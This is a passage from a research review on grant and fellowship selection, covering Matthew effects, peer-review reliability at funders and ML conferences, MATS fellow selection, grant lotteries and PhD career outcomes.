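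Part of the gap arose because fewer losers kept competing. Only 40 percent of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the narrow winners, and Bol and colleagues found that this was not because losers had left academia or the country. They give no single figure for how much of the gap this explains, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of the losers and 44 percent of the winners got the grant. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, the gap of 16 percentage points would have shrunk by about 5 points if the additional applicants had succeeded at the losers' rate, and by about 8 if they had succeeded at the winners' rate. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap.

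The rest could come from reviewers who were impressed by the earlier grant. But the two groups of applicants may not be comparable, because people choose whether to apply. If only the most promising losers tried again, the earlier grant helped the winners by more than the difference between 25 and 44 percent.

### Other funders

The Dutch result may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who got an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who did not. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the overall difference therefore seems to reflect existing differences between winners and losers, and the researchers estimated about a 9 percent chance that the small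 remaining advantage was not real. Results varied widely by funder. In Luxembourg, 46 percent of narrow winners and 14 percent of narrow losers got later grants, while at Canada's health research agency narrow losers were more likely than narrow winners to get them.

Traag and colleagues also modeled all the applicants, including those far from the cutoff. They estimated that an applicant of average quality had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years after a success and a 29 percent chance after a rejection. Earlier funding did not reliably raise reviewers' scores. So in these countries, the Matthew effect seems to arise mainly because funded applicants are more likely to apply again. But the data covered each funder separately, so a rejected scientist who applied elsewhere would look like one who had given up. Most of the funders also had no strict cutoff, so the researchers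 had to estimate one.

A British study illustrates how hard it is to rule out better work as a reason for award winners' later success. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 people who reached the final stage of the Medical Research Council's early-career competitions. Winners later raised more research money than losers, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. Among women, however, winners got more citations than losers. In interviews, women praised the protected research time that came with the awards, and 14 of 24 had taken maternity leave while holding one. For women, the award may have improved the research itself.

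That conclusion is tentative. Stavropoulou and Viney adjusted for age, earlier publications and other recorded differences, but did not compare applicants just above and below a funding cutoff, so the winners may have had better proposals. An effect that is statistically clear for women but not for men also doesn't by itself prove that the effect differs between them. For researchers in general, grants seem to add little output. Stavropoulou and Viney cite an earlier finding that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years.

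### Prizes and papers that already existed

Another way to rule out better work as the explanation is to look at papers scientists published before they won an award, since the award cannot improve a paper already in print. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) does this for biomedical researchers appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder whose appointments are a great honor. It matches each earlier paper with another from the same journal and date that had attracted citations at the same pace, by a scientist who had won other early-career awards but not this one.

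There were 3,636 such pairs. After the appointment, the new investigators' papers received 12 percent more citations than expected, according to MIT News. The increase was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, and articles in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* gained little. The increase was also larger for scientists who had been less well known and for work in new areas of research. These differences support the idea that people rely on reputation when they are unsure about quality.

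The boost was small and brief. The prize appeared to have a much larger effect when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientists, not of each paper. Earlier studies that compared famous and obscure scientists without matching their papers therefore probably exaggerated the Matthew effect.

A modest advantage in citations is compatible with the large gap in Dutch grants. A reader who cites a paper can judge the finished work, while a grant reviewer has to predict what an applicant will do. A grant is also all or nothing, so even a slight preference for past winners can decide who gets it.

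### Do rejected scientists become better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared junior scientists who narrowly won early funding with those who narrowly missed it, and found that the narrow losers who later applied again produced more highly cited work than the narrow winners. Many readers took this as evidence that failure makes people stronger.

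The losers outperformed the winners even after Wang, Jones and Wang adjusted for the possibility that weaker losers had dropped out of the comparison. A larger share of winners had applied again, so the researchers removed the winners with the least-cited work until the shares were equal.

Traag and colleagues argue that this correction can fail. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and each group includes 10 exceptional scientists. Twenty winners apply again, regardless of how their work is going, so only 2 of them are exceptional. Among the losers, only the 10 exceptional scientists apply again. Removing the 10 weakest winners leaves 10 winners, of whom 2 are exceptional, while all 10 losers are. The losers look far better even though rejection has not improved anyone.

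Their data fit this explanation. Among people near the cutoff who applied again five years later, the losers' papers had been cited at 6.35 times the average for their field and the winners' at 3.90 times. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included people near the cutoff who hadn't applied again. It also disappeared for every funder when they looked at ten years instead of five. A reviewer of the study, published in eLife as *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, wrote that the five-year result seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

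Dropout is therefore the more likely explanation, though only a reanalysis of the original applicants, including those who never applied again, could settle the question for that group. If dropout is the explanation, telling rejected newcomers that failure will help them is false comfort. The narrow losers did about as well as the narrow winners, so a field loses good people when they give up.

### How small differences could add up

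Petersen, Riccaboni and colleagues (2012), in *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career*, simulated what could happen when early luck compounds. In their model, 1,000 equally able scientists compete for 1,000 opportunities to publish in each of 100 periods. The chance of getting an opportunity is proportional to a scientist's past output, weighted by how recent it is:

weight of a paper published k periods ago = e^(−ck)

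If c is 0, old papers count as much as new ones, as they might for someone with a long-term contract. If c is 1, which the researchers used to represent short contracts, each paper loses 63 percent of its weight every period, so a scientist who has a bad spell soon has few papers that still count for much.

All the scientists started with the same ability. With c at 0, three-quarters of them were still publishing in period 98. With c at 1, a quarter of the careers had ended by about the second period, and a few lucky scientists took most of the opportunities.

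This is a model of short contracts, not a measurement of their effects, and its simulated scientists can't get a fresh start from an employer who ignores their recent record. It does show that a field can produce a few stars and many early exits even when everyone is equally talented. The researchers also examined the records of 300 physicists and found that output tended to accelerate over a career. Compounding advantages could explain this, but so could scientists getting better at their jobs and acquiring students.

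Universities may also compound advantages. Merton reported that six American universities had awarded 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctorates held by future Nobel laureates. A graduate of one of the six was therefore about eight times as likely as other graduates to win the prize. Roy and colleagues note that a small minority of universities also train most new professors.

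Neither pattern shows how much a prestigious degree itself helps. The leading departments can choose the students they want and also train them well, and some award many more doctorates than others. Isolating the value of the name would require comparing students who were barely admitted with those who were barely rejected.

### What a first AI safety fellowship adds

A research fellowship can give a newcomer to AI safety a reference from a known mentor, co-authors and perhaps a first paper. All of these help with the next application, especially the reference, because employers value references from people they trust. Some of this advantage is probably deserved, since fellows may learn to do better research. A mentor who has worked with someone for three months also knows things about them that an application doesn't show, so an employer who relies on the reference may choose more accurately.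 But an equally able applicant who just missed a place is at a disadvantage because they have no mentor to vouch for them.

A famous mentor can also be a drawback. One of the laureates in Merton's article said that when a young scientist has published only with a well-known scientist, employers wonder who had the ideas. Good independent work later removes the doubt, and the connection becomes an asset. A fellow whose only paper has a prominent co-author might face the same problem.

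The Matthew effect may be stronger in AI safety than in established sciences. The prize study found that reputation mattered most in new areas and for less well-known people, and many fellowship applicants are newcomers with short records. But someone who misses one fellowship can apply to another within months, while a rejected grant applicant may have to wait much longer. These shorter waits could weaken the effect, but only if rejected applicants try again.

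A cutoff study could measure the effect, but no fellowship program appears to have published one. MATS already has much of what it would need, because its mentors rank the final applicants. It would have to keep those rankings and follow applicants on both sides of the cutoff for at least two years, including those who leave the field. It would record their jobs, research and further applications, and compare their earlier work to check that the two groups were similar. Because some people decline offers and others are admitted from the waitlist, the study should compare applicants by whether they got an initial offer, not by whether they took part.

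The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Suppose that two years later, 60 percent of the narrow winners and 40 percent of the narrow losers have full-time jobs in AI safety. A study would need about 95 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each round had 20 people on each side who were close enough to count, this would take five rounds. Detecting a difference of 10 points would require nearly 400 people on each side, so several programs would have to pool their records.

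Programs could test one cause much sooner. Bol and colleagues suggested that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good candidates don't wrongly conclude that they have no chance. A fellowship program could tell a random half of the applicants who narrowly missed an award, then check whether more of them reapply than in the other half.

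## How reliably reviewers pick grants, papers and fellows

An early grant or fellowship can help a researcher for years, so it matters how much luck goes into awarding it. Scores are reliable if different reviewers give the same application similar scores, and valid if they predict the quality of the work that follows. If every reviewer favors applicants from famous universities, the scores may be reliable without being valid. But unreliable scores can't be very valid, because reviewers who disagree can't all be right about how the work will turn out.

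### How much grant reviewers agree

*Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Cole, Cole and Simon, 1981) reports an experiment in which new reviewers scored 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. The foundation had funded about half of them. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss.

Researchers usually measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) calculated it for four Norwegian funders from a database of almost 135,000 reviews. A single review had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites similar figures from other studies, mostly around 0.2, with a few much higher.

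Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, averaging three reviewers' scores gives a reliability of 0.43, and averaging five gives 0.56. It takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders used between three and five reviews per application on average and reached reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65.

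Removing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement to lasting differences between reviewers. Relying on specialists would not help either, because they disagreed with each other somewhat more than general panel members did.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

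But all of these applications had eventually won funding, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can't rank 25 good proposals may still tell good ones from bad. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies that found low reliability had looked at a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18 percent. Across the full range, the combined scores of several reviewers had a reliability of at least 0.6, close to the Norwegian results.

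Discussion makes reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment with mock NIH panels that measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. A panel's consensus is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have reached the same verdict.

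The European Union's Marie Curie grants for researchers seem to be an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers even before they met. But the proposals generally got high scores, and reviewers can give similar scores to a set of strong proposals without agreeing on which is best.

### Papers that two committees reviewed

Papers at leading machine learning conferences help people get into AI safety fellowships, so luck in reviewing papers affects who enters the field. In 2014 the program chairs of one of these conferences, NeurIPS, measured that luck by sending about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent, and each would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

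Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers from 2021. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, compared with the 35 percent expected from random decisions. The 23 percent figure counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the figure is 27 percent.

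Each committee accepted about 200 papers, but they accepted only 99 of the same papers. They agreed mostly on what to reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues also used the committees' notes on borderline papers to work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same if decisions were random |
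|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The last row covers papers that the committees chose to highlight in talks, partly for their broad appeal, so some of the disagreement may be about taste. Still, a program that admits one applicant in 20 will probably choose more arbitrarily than a conference that accepts one paper in four, unless the program has much better information about each candidate.

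Reviewers may also disagree partly because research quality has more than one dimension. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer.

NeurIPS has not published another such experiment since, but two recent papers estimate the noise from public review scores at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that a paper in the top tenth had a 13 percent risk of rejection in 2023 and 25 percent in the 2027 round, whose reviews came out in late 2026.

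The two results are compatible. Huang used final scores, given after reviewers had seen each other's opinions, while Arbuzov and colleagues simulated decisions from first-round scores. They too found no trend in final scores up to 2025. Much of the increase they found also came in the 2027 round, when submissions more than doubled to 40,458. ICLR had fewer reviews per paper that year and a coarser rating scale, and in the simulation these two changes reduced reliability far more than growing disagreement did.

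Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the previous number of reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of reviewers' time. The share of accepted papers that belonged among the best 32 percent would rise only from 58.5 to 60.8 percent. Their simulation defines the best papers as those that many reviewers would rate highest on average, so it measures reliability but not whether reviewers as a group prefer the right papers.

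### Whether good scores predict good research

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse tended to have 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. This relationship held after controlling for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the scores did not just reflect fame.

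Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed these data and were much more pessimistic about the scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 percent of applications, because by then the NIH could rarely fund anything lower. Within that group, scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive.

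Both findings can be right. Li and Agha's sample also included grants with worse scores, from years when money was easier to get, and a relationship is easier to see over a wider range of scores. They also measured an average difference, while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores could distinguish one productive grant from another. Citations vary so much that an average difference of 15 percent is little help in choosing between two proposals.

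Neither study could follow the proposals that the NIH rejected, so neither tests whether panels are good at identifying weak ones. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) came closer by tracing papers from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Reviewers therefore seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

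Grant reviewers also agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because when few applications pass, most of those that one reviewer rejects will also be rejected by the other, even if the two agree only slightly.

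### Predicting how MATS fellows will perform

The most detailed evidence on AI safety comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an online analysis of five rounds of applications to the MATS fellowship. The analysis is unsigned, and MATS does not appear to have confirmed it publicly. It reads like an internal planning document for the autumn 2026 round. It is also consistent with *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants that describes reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. The data are probably genuine, but outsiders can't check them.

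In three rounds before summer 2026, applicants took the same coding test. According to the section *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, successful applicants outscored unsuccessful ones in 70 to 78 percent of possible pairs. But the scores did not predict how highly mentors rated fellows once they were in the program, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three rounds.

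Adding the rest of the application helped somewhat. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, experience and, in the later two rounds, reviewers' scores. These explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds. The analysis describes this as less than 25 percent, but two of its own figures are higher. A quarter is a fair rough summary, but each figure comes from only 55 to 67 fellows, and a model with many predictors will fit a small group partly by chance. Seven useless predictors would, on average, seem to explain about 13 percent of the variation among 55 people.

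A more serious problem is that mentors rated only the people who got in, which makes selection scores look less predictive than they are. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality among all applicants, so that it explains 25 percent of the variation, and a program admits the 5.7 percent with the highest scores. Because the people admitted have similar scores, the correlation among them falls to 0.21, and the score explains only about 4 percent of the variation. With 60 fellows, a correlation of 0.21 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

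MATS did not choose people by the coding test alone, which adds another distortion. Someone who got in despite a poor test result probably had other strengths, such as an excellent reference, so fellows with low scores may do as well as the rest even if coding ability matters. The correlation could even turn slightly negative, as it did in two of the rounds. The results are a reason not to use the test to rank strong candidates, but they don't show that it fails to identify weak ones.

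How well a score predicts mentors' choices depends on the range of applicants compared. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another part of the analysis, looks at an overall application score for people who applied to do empirical research in summer 2026. When an applicant whom mentors later ranked was paired with one they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 82 percent of pairs across the whole pool, but in only 68 percent among finalists.

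Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of quality too. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single general impression accounted for 60 to 69 percent of the variation. Other reviewers scored the fellows' research plans, and *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated with the mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. If the ratings are noisy, no application could predict them very well. Applications predicted later publications better than they predicted ratings, according to *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, though again the samples were small and the model was tested on the same fellows used to build it.

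### How many of the best applicants get in

MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7 percent, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Nobody knows how closely its decisions track applicants' quality, but a simple model shows what different levels of accuracy would mean. Suppose true quality and application scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the program admits the top 5.7 percent by score.

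This would be fairly accurate selection. A score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Three reviews with a combined reliability of 0.43 could therefore have a correlation with true quality of at most about 0.65, and only if the reviewers' shared judgment tracked true quality perfectly.

To get in, an applicant needs a score at least 1.58 standard deviations above average. Someone whose true quality is q standard deviations above average will score 0.5q on average, with a spread of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. The chance of admission is therefore the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

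(1.58 − 0.5q) ÷ 0.87

Someone who only just belongs in the true top 5.7 percent has a q of 1.58 and an 18 percent chance of admission. An outstanding applicant with a q of 3 has only a 46 percent chance. The average for everyone in the true top 5.7 percent is about 26 percent, so the program would admit about 32 of the 126 best applicants. Choosing at random would admit about seven of them.

| Correlation between score and true quality | Share of the true top 5.7% who get in | Average quality of those admitted, in standard deviations above the average applicant |
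|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 1.8 |

A program with noisy selection can therefore miss most of its best applicants without admitting many weak ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the average person admitted is still better than about 84 percent of applicants. Employers might be satisfied with these fellows and never notice that the program rejected stronger applicants.

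In the model, everyone wants the same kind of person, but mentors may not. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the overall application score with rankings by 25 mentors or mentor groups and found correlations from −0.60 to 0.88. Some of the spread is chance, because most rankings covered only 5 to 13 people. But a mentor working on mathematical theory may well have good reason to prefer someone an engineering team would turn down.

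About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Among finalists for empirical research, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 percent. The analysis concludes that returning applicants gained mainly by passing the earlier stages, but this understates their advantage at the last stage. Among these finalists, the ratio between the two groups' rates was lower, at 1.8 rather than 2.4, but the gap was wider, at 11 percentage points rather than 9.

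Returning applicants may have improved or learned how to apply. Weaker applicants may also have given up rather than reapply, a problem that also complicates studies of scientists who reapply for grants after a rejection. The analysis includes no data on how close people came the first time, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Drawing lots among good applications

If reviewers can weed out poor applications but can't rank good ones, a funder could choose among the good ones by lottery. Pier and colleagues' results led to a proposal that the NIH do this. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Experts decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and the academy then picks from those at random. It wanted to reduce the work for assessors and applicants and leave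 less room for unconscious bias. In autumn 2024 it extended the trial to seed funding for early-career researchers.

The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported that winners in the first year of the academy's grant lottery came from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. The academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants accepted the result more readily.

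These results compare rounds before and after the change, so other things may have contributed. More minority scholars applied, so more would have won even if the old reviewers had treated everyone fairly. None of the results so far show whether lottery winners do better or worse research than the people reviewers would have picked. In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram (2025) studied a similar trial that distributed money for improving research culture. Participants were divided over the idea, as the title suggests.

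A lottery also lowers the average quality of those admitted if scores still contain useful information. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, if the program drew 126 names at random from the 252 applicants with the highest scores, it would admit about 26 of the 126 best applicants instead of 32. Average quality would fall from 1.0 to 0.85. That might be acceptable if the lottery saved many hours of interviews, but not if the program already had the scores.

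When candidates are tied, drawing lots doesn't make the selection any worse. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR's 2027 round, 21 percent of papers had an average rating exactly at the cutoff. A conference in that position has to break the ties somehow, and doing it at random at least makes the role of luck clear to authors and to anyone who later reads their résumés.

A fellowship could use a lottery in the same limited way, to fill its last few places from applicants whom a mentor would be equally happy to supervise. Comparing the winners and losers of the draw two years later would measure what the fellowship added, because the two groups should be similar at the start, while people just above a cutoff may already be better than those just below it. If the program also admitted a few people at random regardless of their coding scores, it could learn whether the test predicts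 performance among people it would normally reject.

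## What becomes of PhD holders who leave academic research

Selection for faculty posts is noisy, so many researchers who miss out are as able as those who are selected. Whether their training goes to waste depends on what they do next. According to *Knowledge or science based economy*, the majority of PhD graduates in most countries eventually work outside academia.

A surplus of PhDs relative to faculty posts can cause a private loss, a social loss, or both. The loss is private if the years of training leave someone worse off than their best alternative would have, and social if their skills go unused, because taxpayers and donors paid for much of the training. A chemist who moves to a drug company may earn more than a professor for similar work, in which case neither loss occurs. A physicist who becomes a trader may get rich, but the public no longer benefits from their physics training.

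### Jobs, pay and unemployment

NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025) covers people with US research doctorates in science, engineering and health. In 2023, 908,700 of them had jobs in the US. Universities and four-year colleges employed 38 percent and companies 39 percent, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate*. Most of the others worked for governments, nonprofits or themselves. The median full-time salary was $105,000 at universities and $175,000 at companies, according to NCSES's *Median annual salary of U.S. residing full-time employed doctoral scientists and engineers*.

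| Field of PhD | At universities | At companies | University pay | Company pay | Unemployed | Out of field for lack of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, agriculture, environment | 40% | 34% | $100,000 | $168,000 | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Computing | 34% | 57% | $119,000 | $212,000 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 52% | 34% | $99,000 | $189,000 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Physical and earth sciences | 32% | 46% | $100,000 | $165,000 | 1.2% | 4.2% |
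| Psychology | 34% | 25% | $100,000 | $140,000 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Social sciences | 59% | 16% | $102,000 | $175,000 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Engineering | 24% | 61% | $120,000 | $180,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Health | 50% | 26% | $107,000 | $172,000 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Few people with doctorates are out of work. NCSES's *Unemployment rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers* gives an overall rate of 1.2 percent, and most of the differences between fields are too small to mean much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Education pays* shows the same rate for doctorate holders across all subjects in 2024, compared with 2.2 percent for people with master's degrees and 2.5 percent for those with bachelor's degrees.

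People who have settled for work unrelated to their doctorate don't count as unemployed, even if they wanted a job in their field. The last column, from NCSES's *Involuntarily out-of-field rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers*, counts workers in unrelated jobs at least partly because they could not find work in their field. The rate is only 2.7 percent overall but 5.3 percent in physics. It excludes anyone who changed fields purely for better pay.

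These figures cover PhD holders of all ages, including many who never wanted a faculty post, so the gap between university and company pay does not measure what a particular professor would gain by leaving. The survey also excludes people with foreign doctorates, who hold many American postdocs, and the table leaves out graduates who have moved abroad.

The job market may also have worsened since 2023. BioSpace's *Increasingly Competitive Job Market Worries, Frustrates Biopharma Professionals* quotes a worker who saw hundreds of candidates apply for every post. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026) shows that only 1.2 percent of doctorate holders aged 25 to 64 were unemployed in October 2026. The bureau also reports that the rate among those aged 25 to 34 ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 percent between December 2025 and April 2026.

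British PhD graduates also find work quickly. Vitae's *What do researchers do?* (2026) reports that 91 percent of people who finished doctorates in 2022/23 were working 15 months later and fewer than 3 percent were unemployed. It also reports that 59 percent of those working in the UK had jobs outside higher education. The survey reached 10,690 people, about 45 percent of the year's graduates, and graduates with disappointing careers may have been less willing to answer.

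The share of UK PhD graduates in university research jobs fell from 27 to 22 percent between Vitae's 2022 and 2026 reports, while the share doing research elsewhere rose from 10 to 14 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *More UK PhD graduates looking overseas for jobs, study finds* (2026). Of those in university research jobs, 93 percent had fixed-term contracts.

### Leaving at graduation or after a postdoc

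People who leave academia straight after the PhD start on much higher pay than postdocs. NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* reports that 2024 graduates in the biological and biomedical sciences expected a median salary of $120,000 if they had a nonacademic job and $60,000 if they had a postdoc. In computing the figures were $180,000 and $70,000. These figures cover only people who already had a definite offer, so the gap overstates what someone gave up if they took a postdoc because no company made them an offer.

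Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, compared the later careers of biomedical PhDs who had held a postdoc within three years of the degree with those of PhDs who had not. They linked two national surveys covering 10,402 people who had earned US biomedical PhDs between 1980 and 2010. They kept only subfields in which more than 60 percent of graduates took postdocs, because in other subfields people often took one as a fallback. They adjusted for field, graduation year, demographic differences and signs of ability.

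In the first four years after the PhD, median pay was $44,724 for people who started in a postdoc and $73,662 for those who did not, in 2013 dollars. Ten years after the PhD, when nearly all the postdocs had ended, the former postdocs still earned $12,002 less on average. The gap remained statistically significant through year 13. By year 15 the two groups earned roughly the same, with no sign of the former postdocs pulling ahead.

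Over 15 years, former postdocs in industry earned $239,970 less in present value than industry scientists who had skipped the postdoc, a loss of 21 percent. The loss was 17 percent both in government and nonprofits and in academic research jobs off the tenure track. Most former postdocs did not get the tenured or tenure-track research job that might have justified the loss. Ten years after the PhD, 27.4 percent of those with jobs held one, and 35.1 percent worked in industry. Among the most recent graduates in the study, only 21 percent held a tenured or tenure-track research job.

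### Who chooses a postdoc

Kahn and Ginther acknowledged that graduates of higher-ranked departments, former research assistants and people who finished their PhDs faster were more likely to take a postdoc. If these are signs of ability, former postdocs should have earned more than other PhD holders, and the true cost of a postdoc is higher than the estimate.

Someone who is good at running experiments may be only an average manager. Graduates with attractive company offers are also more likely to skip the postdoc, while some people take one because they can't find another job, so some former postdocs would have earned less even without a postdoc. Leaving out the subfields where postdocs were a common fallback reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people in the remaining subfields may also take a postdoc when they can't find another job.

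Kahn and Ginther replied that if postdocs were simply better suited to academic research, they should at least earn more in academic research jobs off the tenure track, but they earned less. Diethorn and Marschke (2023), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, used the same surveys and found that former postdocs earned about 16 percent more in those jobs, though 16 percent less in industry and 12 percent less overall. The two studies disagree because Kahn and Ginther sorted people by where they worked ten years after the PhD, while Diethorn and Marschke used each person's actual sector in each year. Diethorn and Marschke's method seems better, since only 58 percent of people who ever held one of these academic jobs were in one at the ten-year point.

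Diethorn and Marschke attributed the pay loss in industry to what postdocs learn. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly did basic research, but only 10 percent of former postdocs in industry did. Company jobs more often involved applied research, development, or managing people or projects. Later jobs paid better the more closely they resembled the postdoc.

An earlier version of the paper, Diethorn and Marschke's *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (2021), shows where the loss comes from. Ten years after the PhD, a biologist who spent five years as a postdoc and then five at a company earns less than one who worked for companies the whole time. But the difference mostly disappears when the former postdoc is compared with someone who has also worked for five years since finishing their training. Employers outside academia seem to give the postdoc years little credit, rather than penalizing people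 for them.

This makes a postdoc a poor investment for someone who ends up in industry, but doing one improves the chances of a research career. Diethorn and Marschke estimated that a postdoc made people 21 percentage points more likely to get a tenure-track research post. Among those who went into industry, former postdocs were 12 percentage points more likely to have a research job.

### Whether people use their skills

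Many PhD holders continue to do research after leaving universities. In 2023, 60 percent of all employed US doctorate holders surveyed did research and development as one of their two main activities, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. At least 36 percent of those working outside universities must have done so, even if everyone at a university did. NCSES also reports that research and development was the single main activity of only 39 percent of all employed doctorate holders.

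In Kahn and Ginther's data, 72 percent of people who had taken a postdoc were doing research ten years after the PhD, compared with 45 percent of those who had not. Among people doing research outside academia, 94 percent said their job was related to their PhD.

In Britain, 77 percent of recent doctoral graduates told Vitae that they used their research skills most or all of the time. If everyone working in higher education said so, about 61 percent of those working elsewhere must have said so too. Fourteen percent of all the graduates said that the doctorate was neither required for their job nor an advantage in getting it. Even if all of them worked outside higher education, they would be only about a quarter of the graduates there.

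### Humanities and engineering

The survey of US doctorates doesn't cover the humanities, so the evidence on humanities PhDs comes from a general survey of college graduates that includes few of them. In 2019, 61 percent of humanities PhDs taught in higher education, compared with 27 percent of all PhDs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *State of the Humanities 2022* (2022). Engineering PhDs rely much less on universities, with 61 percent working for companies.

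Pay also differs by field. The median humanities PhD earned $80,000 in 2018, $24,000 less than the median for all PhDs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. An older comparison from the Academy put the median at $77,000 in the humanities and $125,000 in engineering. Low faculty pay in the humanities accounts for part of this gap.

Yet 90 percent of humanities PhDs were satisfied with their jobs in 2019, almost the same as the 91 percent for all PhDs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Job Satisfaction of Humanities Ph.D. Recipients*. Fewer were very satisfied, at 43 percent compared with 51 percent. Satisfaction was about as high among humanities PhDs working outside academia as among those inside it. Inside Higher Ed's *How New Humanities Ph.D.s Fare* reports that the gap between these two groups was 11 points in 2015. The survey included so few humanities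 PhDs that chance could account for much of the change.

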